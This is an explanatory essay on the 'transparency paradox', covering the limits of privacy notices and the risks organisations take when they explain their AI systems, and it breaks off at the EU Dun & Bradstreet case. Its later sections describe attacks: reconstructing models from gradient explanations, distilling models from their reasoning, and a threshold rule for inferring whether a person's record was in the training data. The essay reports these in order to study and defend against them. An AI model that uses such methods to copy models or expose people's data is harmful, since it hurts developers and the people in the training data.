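# The transparency paradox, from privacy notices to AI disclosure

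## What is the transparency paradox in privacy notices?

The transparency paradox refers to two separate arguments about the limits of disclosure. The older one concerns privacy notices, the documents in which websites, apps and other services describe what they do with people's data. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011), Helen Nissenbaum argued that people will not read or understand a notice detailed enough to inform them, and that a notice short enough to read leaves out what matters. The newer one concerns artificial intelligence. The lawyer Andrew Burt argued in 2019 that information about an AI system brings benefits but also creates new risks for whoever discloses it. Two other papers use the name for different problems. *The Transparency Paradox* (Bernstein, 2012) is about factory workers whose output can suffer when managers watch them closely, and *Three Paradoxes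 of Big Data* (Richards and King, 2013) applies the name to companies that collect everyone's data while keeping their own methods secret.

### Notice-and-consent

Nissenbaum, a professor of information science, was writing about notice-and-consent, an approach to protecting privacy in which a company tells people how it will use their data and lets them accept or leave. In *Murky Consent*, the legal scholar Solove (2024) describes the American version, in which an organisation posts a notice and people count as consenting if they keep doing business with it or fail to opt out.

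*Notice After Notice-and-Consent* (Susser, 2019) traces the notice-and-consent model to a 1973 report by the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. The report combined procedural rules with substantive ones, such as a requirement that data be reliable for their intended use. In 2000 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, issued its own version for websites, which kept notice, choice, access and security but dropped most of the substantive rules. Businesses could then use people's information however they wanted, as long as they told users first and the users went ahead. US privacy regulation still rests on this arrangement, according to *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (2026).

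Nissenbaum gives two reasons for the appeal of notice and consent. First, many people define the right to privacy as a right to control information about oneself, and a choice between accepting and leaving looks like control. Second, it fits a free market, because if personal data are part of the price of a service, a buyer who knowingly pays that price has no complaint and regulators don't need to intervene. Susser adds that enforcement is cheap, since the FTC only has to check that companies follow the terms they wrote. In other work, Nissenbaum disputes the definition of privacy as control, but her paradox does not depend on that dispute.

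### The argument

By 2011 many people agreed that notice-and-consent was working badly. The people Nissenbaum calls "critical adherents" wanted to repair it by asking users to opt in instead of leaving them to opt out, asking when they might stop and think, and replacing long policies with something like a nutrition label. Nissenbaum accepts most of their complaints but argues that the repair cannot work.

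A person can make a meaningful choice to accept or leave only if she knows what she is accepting. The notice therefore has to tell her whatever could reasonably change her mind: which other companies receive the data, exactly what they receive, what they have promised, what anyone does to anonymize it, and what happens to it after that.

If a company writes all of this down, with every condition and exception, hardly anyone will read it. *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* cites McDonald and Cranor's estimate that an average user would need about 244 hours a year to read the policy of every website they visit. It also cites work by Reidenberg and colleagues in which even privacy experts disagreed about what policies meant. People often consent even when they don't understand the policy. In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) quizzed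 293 parents on the policy of a children's app. Where the design let parents who failed the quiz consent anyway, 97.3% of them did.

A company can shorten its privacy notice to a summary that is quick to read, but Nissenbaum argues that the details it leaves out are exactly the ones the reader needs. Writing the summary more clearly does not restore them.

Consent needs a notice that people can understand and that accurately describes what happens to their data, but these two requirements usually conflict. Nissenbaum (2011) wrote that "transparency of textual meaning and transparency of practice conflict in all but rare instances". *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* (Barocas and Nissenbaum, 2014) restated this as a conflict between "simplicity and fidelity".

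In rare cases, a one-line notice can be complete because there is little to disclose. An endnote gives the example of a service that shares personal information with no one and destroys it after each session.

### A one-line notice for behavioural advertising

Nissenbaum's own example is behavioural advertising, in which companies record what people do online and use the record to choose which ads to show them. Imagine that a news site posts this:

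> We share information about your visit with advertising partners, who use it to show you relevant ads.

Anyone can follow it, and it may well be true. It omits:

- Who the partners are. A list of ad servers that Nissenbaum consulted in April 2011 had 2,766 entries, and an undated page by a software maker, Objective Development's *Tracking*, puts the same list at about 4,000. No one site need deal with all of them, but the visitor cannot tell which ones this site deals with.
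- What "information about your visit" covers. It could be the address of one page, or it could include clicks, an IP address and a browsing history.
- Whose promises apply. The site has a privacy policy and so does each advertising company it contracts with, as Barocas and Nissenbaum (2009), in *On Notice*, point out.
- What a refusal would stop. Tracking (recording what someone does) is different from targeting (choosing ads for her), and a site could stop the second while carrying on with the first.
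- What anonymity is worth. A company may drop a person's name and keep a persistent identifier that still picks out the same browser tomorrow.
- How long any of it will stay true, given that companies can change their policies at short notice and new firms keep joining the trade.

Put the answers back and the line turns into a long document that sends its reader off to other companies' long documents.

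The site in this example may also be unable to write the full version. Nissenbaum guesses that only a handful of experts could piece together the whole story, and that most website owners who contract with ad networks are not among them. A company that doesn't know the whole story can't fix that by making its notice longer or shorter.

Barocas and Nissenbaum went further in 2014, arguing that companies gather data for uses they have not yet thought of, which no notice can describe in advance. Data from people who consent can also reveal information about people who do not. The retailer Target studied the purchases of customers who had used its baby shower registry, found the shopping habits that went with pregnancy, and looked for the same habits in other customers' records. Those other customers had never told Target they were pregnant, and a better notice on the registry would not have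 helped them.

### The objection from medicine

Hospitals seem to have avoided this problem. Patients sign consent forms for operations they only partly understand, and most people still regard the consent as real. By the same reasoning, partial understanding ought to be enough for consent to a website's privacy notice.

Nissenbaum replies that patients sign because they trust the system behind the form, not because the form itself persuades them. They trust the surgeon's years of training, state and board certification, peer oversight, professional codes, and the system's interest in their getting better. According to the 2014 article, when a treatment is unusual, riskier than normal, or part of a study, clinicians and researchers must first satisfy expert peers and review boards that the likely benefit justifies the risk. The patient then chooses among options that other people have already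 checked, whereas online the user's click is usually the only check.

*Why we must remember where informed consent comes from*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, discusses another difference that the privacy scholar Woody Hartzog has pointed out. Doctors and researchers developed informed consent for rare and dangerous decisions, not for the many small permission requests people get on phones and websites every day.

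The reply is plausible, though Nissenbaum supports her account of why patients sign with little more than a magazine article. But it concedes that medicine has not found a form that is both complete and easy to understand. Medicine has instead made the patient's ignorance less dangerous by having someone else rule out the worst options first. If that is why consent works in hospitals, we need to work out who should rule out which options on the internet, and by what standard.

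### Contextual integrity

Nissenbaum's standard is contextual integrity, her theory that privacy means information flowing according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it. A patient expects her doctor to show her records to a specialist, but she would be appalled if the doctor sold them to a marketing company. The records are the same in both cases, but the recipient and the terms differ.

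Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes any such norm by five parameters: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and the condition under which it is shared, which she calls the transmission principle. Consent is one possible transmission principle. Others include confidentiality, sale, a legal requirement and a judge's warrant. A flow of information can therefore be wrong even if the person clicked "I agree", and can be right without their agreement, as when public health officials need patients' data to contain a disease.

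The 2011 essay makes two recommendations based on the theory. One is to identify the familiar activity that an online activity resembles and apply the same norms. For example, search engines are newer than libraries, but people use them for much the same purposes, such as researching a subject or satisfying their curiosity. Many public libraries keep records of this kind confidential and delete them promptly. Nissenbaum concludes that search companies should hold search histories in strict confidence and perhaps delete them promptly too, which would lower the risk that the histories are leaked, that companies are forced to hand them over, or that companies are later tempted to sell them. It should make no difference that the same company also owns an advertising business.

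For activities with no clear precedent, she also recommends deriving rules from the activity's purpose. She imagines a politician's website where citizens can respond. Its purpose is frank political discussion, and people will be guarded if they expect the campaign to pass on their views for money or favours. So the campaign should not be free to take whatever digital traces its visitors leave.

Such rules would also make honest notices shorter. A search company forbidden to share search histories would have no recipients to list, which is close to the case in Nissenbaum's endnote.

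The conclusion depends heavily on the choice of analogy. An advertising company might say that a free search engine resembles commercial television more than a library. Nissenbaum replies that how a service earns money does not determine its norms, since private hospitals and universities charge fees and people still hold them to the standards of medicine and teaching. In the 2019 article, she presumes in favour of existing norms, arguing that they reflect a settled compromise between many interests. She admits that critics may call this naïve where powerful people shaped the compromise. As a safeguard, she tests both old and new practices against the interests of those affected, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting.

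AI agents can make contextual integrity harder to apply. An agent can turn one instruction into actions across several services, so it may be hard to say in advance which setting's norms apply. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) reports disagreement over whether the theory needs revising or replacing. In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) think it handles AI that infers one kind of data from another better than rival theories do. Laws that protect only listed categories of data are vulnerable to such inferences, whereas contextual integrity also considers who receives the information and why.

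Consent still has a role in this argument. In 2011 Nissenbaum allowed that notice-and-consent might be the best approach available while better supports develop, and she promised "a robust role for informed consent" once they exist. Her tone later hardened. *Helen Nissenbaum Featured in Harvard Business Review* (2018), from EPIC, a US privacy organisation that she advises, gives the title of her interview as "Stop Thinking About Consent: It Isn't Possible and It Isn't Right". Even there, judging by the extract in IAPP's *Nissenbaum on why consent isn't the issue*, she was criticising colleagues who keep trying to perfect the consent mechanism when they could be working out proper limits on where data may go.

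### A strict paradox, or a trade-off?

Nissenbaum's transparency paradox is not a paradox in the strict sense, because it does not draw a contradiction from premises that all look true. Her own exception shows that a notice can be both short and complete when the practice it describes is simple. The conflict therefore comes from complicated practices, and companies could choose simpler ones.

"Trade-off" is more accurate but too mild. In an ordinary trade-off, people give up some of one good to get some of another and reach a tolerable compromise. She claims that no tolerable compromise exists for something like behavioural advertising, because a notice short enough to understand contains too little information to support a choice.

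That claim assumes that the missing details would affect people's decisions. Few dispute that long notices go unread, and any summary omits something, but an omission does harm only if the reader would have cared about it. If most people decide on three or four facts, such as whether the company sells their data, a short notice with those facts would serve them well enough. Nissenbaum defends the assumption with examples and with a study she co-wrote on how Google retains its search logs. She does not measure how many people would choose differently if they knew the omitted details, and the share could easily vary between services.

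Susser instead questions what a notice is for. He agrees that consent has failed, but thinks the usual criticisms don't defeat the case for notice. Informed consent must meet a very high standard because a person gives up rights by consenting. A brief warning that a cloud-storage service sends documents to a third party falls well short of that standard, but it could still prompt a user to ask where her files are going. A short, incomplete notice is useful for that purpose, so Nissenbaum's paradox is much less of a problem. Susser does assume that firm rules on data use already protect people, much as Nissenbaum wants. In 2019, he doubted that the United States would pass such rules soon, and saw that as another reason to keep its existing notices.

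## Do shorter notices, labels or software readers solve the problem?

Researchers can test the two halves of Nissenbaum's paradox separately. The evidence against long notices is much stronger than the evidence against short ones.

### The cost of reading everything

The estimate of 244 hours a year comes from McDonald and Cranor's *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008). They collected the policies of the 75 most popular websites in a set of search data from 2005. The policies ran from 144 to 7,669 words, with a median of 2,514. They assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute, which is typical of people with a high-school education. To estimate the number of websites visited in a year, they multiplied monthly counts from Nielsen, an audience-measurement company, by twelve and cut the total by about 30% because people return to the same sites.

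> 2,514 words ÷ 250 words a minute ≈ 10 minutes per policy
>
> 10 minutes × 1,462 websites ≈ 244 hours a year

That is about 40 minutes a day, at a time when Americans spent about 72 minutes a day online. (The paper's conclusion gives 201 hours, which does not match its own calculation.)

People could skim instead. McDonald and Cranor gave each of 212 people one of six policies, asked them five questions about it, and discarded 44 results as outliers. Finding just the company's street address took about 6 minutes, which still adds up to 154 hours a year. Answering all five questions took a median of 18 to 26 minutes, depending on the policy. That is longer than it should take to read the policy straight through, so the 244-hour estimate probably understates the time people would need to understand what they read.

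The estimate has weak points. Nielsen did not count how many sites people visit in a year, and someone who worries only about credit card theft can ignore any site that doesn't take cards. But someone who compares several sites before choosing one might need twice as long. Nissenbaum's argument holds either way, since few people would spend even a quarter of the estimated time.

*Improving consumer comprehension* (2019), a review by the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research organisation, cites browsing data from over 90,000 US households. Only one or two in every thousand people shopping for software opened the licence agreement.

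A shorter notice does not help if nobody opens it. In *Against Notice Skepticism in Privacy (and Elsewhere)*, the legal scholar Calo (2012) describes trying to compare long and short privacy policies as websites normally display them. He and a colleague had to abandon the comparison because none of the participants clicked on either version.

### Privacy labels

A label can avoid that problem if it appears where people will see it. In 2010 Kelley, Cranor and colleagues tested a privacy "nutrition label", a one-page grid modelled on the panel on food packaging. Each row covers a type of information, and coloured squares show how the company uses it. Dark red means the company collects and uses the information in that way, and light blue means it does not. Two other squares mark uses that people can opt out of and uses that they must opt into.

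Privacy Patterns' *Privacy Labels*, an entry in an online catalogue of privacy designs, describes how the researchers divided 764 people at random between five formats:

| Format | People |
|---|---|
| Full label | 188 |
| Short table, without the rows for information the company does not collect or use | 167 |
| Short text | 169 |
| Full privacy policy | 162 |
| Layered notice, with a summary on top of the full policy | 78 |

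People did best with the full label, followed by the short table and the short text. The layered notice did no better than the full policy. The full label beat its own shortened versions, so the fixed layout and vocabulary seem to have helped more than brevity did.

*A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies* (2009), an earlier experiment with 749 users, had less encouraging results. It compared three formats using six companies' policies, and users did not reliably understand any of them. They answered faster but less accurately with layered notices, much as Nissenbaum would predict.

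Even the better result doesn't address part of her argument. In a comprehension test, an answer is correct if it matches the policy, but the policy itself may be a poor description of what happens. A grid also has no room for the details in her advertising example, such as which companies receive a visitor's browsing history.

### Whether a clearer notice changes anything

*Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (Ben-Shahar and Chilton, 2016) reports a survey experiment that tested the presentation techniques regulators and consumer groups recommend, along with a warning box listing only the practices people would least expect. None of the techniques improved people's understanding of the notice or changed how willing they were to disclose personal information.

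Ben-Shahar had already co-written a book arguing that mandatory disclosure fails, so he and his co-author on the paper expected readers to be suspicious if the results agreed with him. They therefore circulated a draft of the paper before collecting the data, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*. This makes it harder to suspect them of changing the question to fit the results.

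The two experiments probably reached different results because their participants paid different amounts of attention to the notices. Kelley and colleagues asked people to find answers in a policy, which is easier when the page is well organised. Ben-Shahar and Chilton's respondents were deciding whether to disclose information about themselves, and a clear notice does little for someone who barely looks at it. Visiting most websites is more like the second situation. The idea that labels improve understanding but not behaviour doesn't fully explain the difference, because Ben-Shahar and Chilton found no gain in understanding either.

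Design details also matter. Between May and July 2018, the Behavioural Insights Team ran six online experiments for the British government, set on shopping, price-comparison and social media sites. In its guide for businesses, the team recommends presenting key terms as questions and answers, illustrating them with icons, and giving information in short chunks at the right moment. But it says the evidence is mixed for shorter terms, simpler language and summary tables, which are the usual proposals for reform.

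The lack of any change in behaviour is harder to interpret. The respondents may not have minded the practices, in which case a short notice is enough and the details Nissenbaum says it leaves out matter less than she thinks. Or they may have minded but thought refusing wasn't worth the trouble, in which case even a perfect notice wouldn't change what they do.

Ben-Shahar (2017) later told Congress that, according to his research, simplified disclosures would not affect the behaviour of consumers or of the companies collecting their data. His experiment, a survey of consumers, supports his claim about them but cannot show how companies respond.

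### Calo's reply

Calo agrees that tables, icons and labels bring only marginal improvements, but he objects that critics want to abandon notice after testing only the kinds that use words and symbols. He proposes "visceral notice", which informs people through the experience of using a product.

Some of his examples rely on familiarity. Lawmakers in Japan and the United States proposed that phone cameras make a shutter sound, so that people nearby would know when someone took a picture. Other examples rely on psychological reactions. In one experiment, people disclosed more on a survey page with bright colours and a cartoon devil than on an official-looking one, so a website collecting sensitive data could use a formal design to make visitors more cautious. In another experiment, people paid for coffee more often when a picture of eyes hung near the honesty box, and the effect was as strong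 in week nine as in week two.

An honesty box is very different from a website, and most of these studies measured what people did rather than what they knew. Calo admits this, and cites preliminary results from his own research in which people believed that a casual-looking website collected and kept less information than a formal one. This supports his claim that design can change beliefs, but a company could also use a friendly design to make people underestimate what it collects. Waldman (2018) similarly argues that user-friendly designs for privacy notices can manipulate readers.

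Visceral notice conveys even less detail than a label. Someone who hears a shutter sound learns that she has been photographed, but not where the photograph will go.

Calo's idea of "showing" does better on this point. The company shows each user what it has done with her data instead of describing in general terms what it might do. By 2012 Google had a page where users could see and change the interests it had guessed for them. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, ran a testing programme that showed users the data it had gathered and asked for approval before sending anything to its servers. Such a notice can be short and accurate because it covers one person's data, but it still cannot describe uses that the company has not yet thought of.

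Calo suggests putting the remaining detail in a second notice written for regulators, journalists and campaigners. Courts sometimes assume that customers have read the terms, and he thinks courts would be less likely to assume this if the longer notice were openly meant for experts. Writing it may also change the company. Calo cites the legal scholar Peter Swire on a 1999 US law that made financial institutions describe how they share data. To write the notices, many of them had to find out, often for the first time, where their customers' data went, which is evidence against Ben-Shahar's claim about companies.

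Two notices would remove the need to fit everything into one document, but they would not produce informed consent in Nissenbaum's sense, because the customer would still decide without the details. She would rely on the experts to notice a bad practice and on someone having the power to stop it.

### Software that reads the policy

Software could instead read the full policy for each user. Before language models, a standard called P3P let websites publish their policies in a machine-readable form, which a browser could check against the user's preferences. McDonald and Cranor noted in 2008 that popular browsers supported it but most people had never come across it. P3P also required companies to code their policies, whereas a language model can work from the ordinary text.

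A language model could remove most of the 244 hours of reading. It also weakens Nissenbaum's objection to summaries, because a user can ask about anything the summary left out. If she has told the software what matters to her, she does not need to know which questions to ask.

The accuracy of software that reads privacy policies is hard to judge because researchers usually score it against human readers' answers, and even experts disagree about these policies. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, decided against using language models to analyse policies because they considered the models unreliable. Models have improved considerably since then, so it is fairer to imagine one that makes no mistakes and ask what it could learn.

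King and colleagues' subject is a good test. They studied what six American AI developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) disclosed about their use of people's chatbot conversations. They collected 28 documents, mostly as they stood in May 2025, and coded them by hand, with a second team member reviewing each person's work. They drew their questions mainly from California's privacy law.

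Software handles some of the difficulties of reading privacy policies well. OpenAI described its practices in six documents: a main policy, an addendum and four FAQ pages. A program can follow the links and combine the answers. It can also find a precise term, such as Anthropic's rule of keeping chats for thirty days if the user opts out of training and for five years otherwise.

Other answers were not in the documents, so even a perfect reader could only point out the gaps. Amazon's privacy policy did not mention AI training, and the researchers had to rely on a notice inside its chatbot. Meta wrote that it keeps information "as long as we need it" to provide its products, comply with the law or protect its interests. Several companies wrote that they "may" use data in some way, which is true whether or not they do.

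The paper contains an example of how hard the policies are to interpret. King and colleagues write in the main discussion that Google may train on images users upload and gives them no clear way to opt out of training on their chats, but their summary tables contradict both points. Whether the policies or the researchers caused the confusion, a program that matched one version would be wrong according to the other.

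Policies also change, and several did so during the study. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it would switch from training on chats only with users' permission to training on them unless users opted out. Most of the companies emailed customers about substantial changes to the main policy but not about changes to the documents beneath it. Software could check those documents every day, which few people would do, but it could not take back a conversation that a company had already used to train a model.

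The last problem is the lack of choice. After Anthropic's switch, all six companies appeared to train on consumers' chats by default, while business customers were typically exempt. A well-informed user could opt out with some of the companies, use the temporary chats that OpenAI and Google offered, or run an open model on her own computer. People who never used a chatbot had fewer options. Five of the six companies acknowledged training on public web data, which can include personal information about people who never saw a notice.

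King and colleagues conclude that longer, more detailed disclosures would not solve the problem. They want companies to describe their practices clearly in a standard format. They also want companies to ask permission before training on chats and to filter out personal information by default. The filtering would protect people who never read a policy or ask software to read one for them.

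## What can it cost an organisation to explain its AI?

Software that reads every document would ease Nissenbaum's paradox, which comes from the limits of the reader. But it could make Burt's worse, because his is about the risks an organisation takes by disclosing information, and those risks grow as readers get better at using what they read.

Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara (2025), in *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, write that explaining an AI system helps developers find errors, helps regulators check that a model complies with the law, and helps people understand decisions that went against them. *Socially Responsible AI Algorithms* (2021) describes the other side of the "transparency paradox" in AI: people can hack explanations, and releasing more information may make a system easier to attack. How serious these risks are depends on what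 the organisation discloses and who wants to exploit it.

### Copying a model from its explanations

A model explanation describes why a model gave a particular output. Many explanation tools start from the gradient, which measures, for each input, how quickly the output would change if that input rose slightly. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) showed that someone can use these gradients to reconstruct the model.

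Their simplest case is a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

> f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ
>
> gradient of f = (w₁, w₂, …, wₙ)

The gradient of a linear model is its list of weights, whatever the input. Imagine a lender that adds 2 points for every $1,000 of an applicant's income, subtracts 3 for every $1,000 of debt and adds 5 for every year in her current job. An applicant with $40,000 of income, $10,000 of debt and four years in the job scores 80 − 30 + 20 = 70. If the lender tells her only the score, she has one equation with three unknown weights and needs at least two more scores to work them out. If the lender also gives her the gradient, (2, −3, 5), she has the whole model and can score anyone.

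The two-layer neural networks that Milli and colleagues analysed are linear in pieces. Each hidden unit is on for some inputs and off for others, and the gradient changes only when a unit switches. The change in the gradient at a switch gives that unit's weights, apart from their sign, which the attacker works out in a second step. Under certain conditions, an attacker can recover a network with h hidden units in roughly h log h queries, however many inputs it has. Without gradients, the number of queries also grows with the number of inputs.

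The researchers then tried this on image classifiers they had trained themselves. They queried each classifier and trained some copies on its ordinary outputs alone and others on its gradients as well. One classifier was a small network that recognised handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection. Its copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries with gradients, compared with 1,000 ordinary queries. For VGG11 and ResNet-18, two larger networks that classified colour photographs, gradients reduced the number of queries only tenfold. Averaging many nearby gradients, as some explanation tools do to produce a clearer picture, gave practically no protection against copying.

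These attacks only work if an organisation returns a full gradient for any input an outsider submits. A bank that tells a rejected applicant her two main reasons discloses much less, and she could not realistically apply a thousand times. The gain was also smaller on larger networks, so the result may not hold for today's language models, which are far larger than any network in the experiments and which competitors copy in a different way.

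### Why AI companies hide raw reasoning

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but competitors can also distil them without permission. A model's reasoning, the text it produces while working through a problem, is among its most valuable outputs. That text is also often the closest thing users have to an explanation of the answer.

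When OpenAI released its o1-preview model in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning and hid the raw text. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives "competitive advantage" as one reason, along with user experience and the company's wish to monitor the raw reasoning. OpenAI thought this monitoring would work only if it did not train the model to make its reasoning presentable. It acknowledged that hiding the reasoning had disadvantages. According to Anthropic's documentation, users of its Claude models also see either a summary of the reasoning or none of it.

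Anthropic has since accused three Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to copy its abilities (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). By Anthropic's account, MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of these exchanges and mainly targeted Claude's skill at coding and using software tools, so ordinary answers are evidently worth copying too. Lichtenberg (2026), reporting the accusation for *Fortune*, placed it in a long-running debate over what counts as fraud and what is standard industry practice.

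Some evidence suggests that hiding a model's exact reasoning makes copying less effective. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) describes an OpenAI experiment on coding and defensive security tasks, in which models that learned from exact reasoning did better than models that learned from high-level summaries. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, warns that extracted reasoning can help others reproduce a model's capabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic also treat copying as a safety problem, and Anthropic argues that copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards against misuse.

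Burt's paradox is unusually clear here, because a customer who wants to check the model and a competitor who wants to copy it need the same detail. O’Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to notice when an automated process is going wrong, ideally before it does damage. He accepts that the reasoning is not always reliable, but considers it a useful early warning. A summary may omit the step that would have alerted customers.

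Companies might hide less of the reasoning from everyone else if they could stop distillers in other ways, such as by reliably identifying them. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%.

### Leaking the training data

Explanations can also expose the people whose data a company used to build its model. They can help someone work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, which is called membership inference. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with diabetes, anyone who learned that a woman's record was in the data would also learn her diagnosis. The hospital may then be held responsible for the harm to her.

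Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, tested whether explanations make this easier. Models tend to be more confident about records they have seen in training. When a model is confident, a small change to any one input barely affects its answer, so the numbers in the explanation are small and close together. The attacker measures how widely they spread and applies a simple rule:

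An attacker can use the variance of a model's explanation to guess whether a record was in the training data. If the variance is at or below a set threshold, the attacker guesses that the record was included, and otherwise that it was not.

To choose the threshold, the attacker can train a similar model on similar data, where she already knows which records she used.

The researchers attacked models built from six datasets. Half of the records they tested came from the training data, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Their attack beat guessing on shopping records and on records of hospital stays in Texas. It failed on two collections of images and on two tables with far fewer columns, one from the US census and one about diabetic patients. The models for those two tables performed about as well on new records as on their training records, which left the attacker little difference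 to detect.

An outsider may not need the explanation to carry out the attack. When Shokri and colleagues combined the explanation with the model's prediction and its error on each record, the attack worked no better than with the most informative of the three alone. An organisation that already publishes detailed predictions may therefore add little risk by explaining them.

Explanations by example are much more dangerous. Some tools explain a decision by showing the training records that influenced it most, which discloses those records outright. Shokri and colleagues could reconstruct almost all of some datasets by querying such a tool repeatedly. People from minorities were especially at risk, because unusual records tend to have more influence on a model.

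*DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) later found a stronger attack and a partial remedy. It tested 15 explanation methods on three image datasets, the kind of data on which the 2019 attack had failed. It measured the share of training records an attacker could identify while wrongly flagging only one in a thousand other records. For SmoothGrad, a widely used explanation method, the new attack identified 10.38% of training records on one dataset, compared with 0.2% for an attack based on the 2019 work.

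To reduce the leakage, the researchers searched for safer settings for each explanation method. Where a method had no settings to adjust, they capped its extreme values, removed the weakest ones and added random noise. These changes reduced leakage by 46.5% to 95%, with an average loss of usefulness of at most about 3.3%. For comparison, they retrained the models with differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one record can affect the result. Retraining sometimes reduced leakage further but made the models themselves 2.5% to 10% less useful.

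The trade-off between explanation and privacy therefore looks easier than it did in 2019, but the 3.3% figure depends on how Ben Hmida and colleagues measured usefulness, which was by how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. A tool that gave everyone the same explanation would score perfectly on that measure and be worthless. They also offer no formal guarantee, so a better attack could reverse some of the gain, just as their own attack showed that image models were less safe than they had seemed. Allana and colleagues, who reviewed 57 studies of privacy and explanation, consider the problem far from resolved.

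### Gaming the rule

People may find a model easier to game once they know how it works, which makes its predictions worse. Milli and colleagues make this point, citing *Strategic Classification*, a 2016 paper by Hardt and colleagues.

Suppose the applicant from the earlier example learns that every $1,000 of debt lowers her score by 3 points. She could pay off some of the debt, which would make her a safer borrower. Or she could move it into a relative's name for a month, which would raise her score just as much without changing the risk. If enough applicants moved their debt this way, the score would stop predicting who repays.

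A counterfactual explanation states how the result would have changed had the person's data been different. "We would have approved you with $5,000 less debt" tells an honest applicant what to change and a dishonest one what to falsify. How much disclosure harms an organisation depends on the inputs its system uses. A lender loses little by revealing a rule about things that are hard to fake, or that make people more likely to repay. A bank would lose far more by revealing how it detects fraud, since many of the people most interested in that information would be trying to avoid detection.

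Organisations can make their own explanations misleading. Huang and Hooker found this with insurance pricing models whose explanations looked fair although their decisions were still biased.

### Lawsuits and lost trust

A disclosure can become evidence in a lawsuit. Suppose a company tells investors its hiring software is free of bias, but a report it has to publish under a state AI law describes tests in which older applicants did worse. An investor can compare the two documents. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (2026), from the American law firm Cooley, argues that such a company could face claims under the AI law and also under securities, fraud or consumer protection law.

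There is only weak evidence that this is already happening. Cooley's lawyers cite Cornerstone Research's count of 16 AI-related securities class actions in 2025, up 7% from 2024 and 129% from 2023. The 7% increase is one extra case, and investors can sue over false claims about AI whether or not the company has filed a report. The lawyers accept that the legal theory is old, but predict that new laws will make companies "speak more often, more precisely and to more audiences", giving opponents more statements to compare.

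A company can avoid much of this risk by making sure its marketing matches its records. It has less control when a disclosure reveals a real fault, but keeping quiet would not remove the harm, and someone else could still discover the fault.

Disclosure can also reduce trust. In *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann reported thirteen experiments in which people who disclosed that they had used AI were trusted less than people who did not. But the loss of trust was greater when someone else exposed the AI use, so concealing it is risky. The experiments tested only admissions of AI use, so they do not show that explaining how a system reached a decision would have the same effect.

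### Is secrecy a good defence?

Computer security researchers have long criticised "security by obscurity", the practice of protecting a system by hiding how it works. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, trace the criticism to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military communication system should remain secure even if the enemy knows its design. They concede that secrecy can slow attackers, who must first work out what they are facing. But an organisation that relies on secrecy can easily overestimate its own safety, and it shuts out researchers who might have found and reported the flaws.

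Their main example is anonymised data. Organisations once published datasets with names removed and assumed this protected the people in them. Researchers then identified people in data that AOL and Netflix had released, and organisations became more cautious about publishing such data. The work also helped researchers develop better ways to measure privacy, including differential privacy.

Openness in this sense does not require publishing everything immediately. A researcher who finds a flaw often tells the developer first and the public later. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also distinguishes between audiences. It argues that companies can publish general details about risks without undermining security, especially when other AI systems have already demonstrated those risks. They can give sensitive commercial information to the government instead, provided the government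 keeps it safe. This may add little work, since companies already produce much of this information for their own use.

These arguments are strongest against the worry that disclosure helps attackers find weaknesses, and much weaker against the worry that it helps competitors copy the model. A cipher's designer can publish the method because its security depends on a separate secret key. A commercial model has no such key. Its weights are the valuable part, and if the model is linear, one gradient reveals them all. Confidential reports to government avoid the risk of copying, and trade secret law may offer some protection, but neither gives a customer an explanation.

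On privacy, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out that most of the information people want from AI developers contains no personal data. That answers the privacy concern for a report on how a company tests its models, but not for the explanations of individual decisions that Shokri and colleagues attacked. Hall and colleagues recognise that training data is a new difficulty. Security engineers can usually publish a system's design and keep its users' data private, but an AI model's behaviour depends on the data it was trained on.

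They also find that gaming has no good parallel in security. A sound cipher works just as well after its designer publishes it, but a measure of creditworthiness may work less well once applicants know how to game it. A lender can therefore have good grounds to show an auditor its exact scoring rule but give applicants only the main reasons for a decision.

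## How do courts and AI transparency rules deal with these problems?

European law already has a version of this arrangement for people turned down by software. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union set out what a company must explain to such a person and what it may show only to an authority or a court.

### A refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known in the case as CK, based on an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide this information, but the company went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused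 it from telling CK more than it already had.

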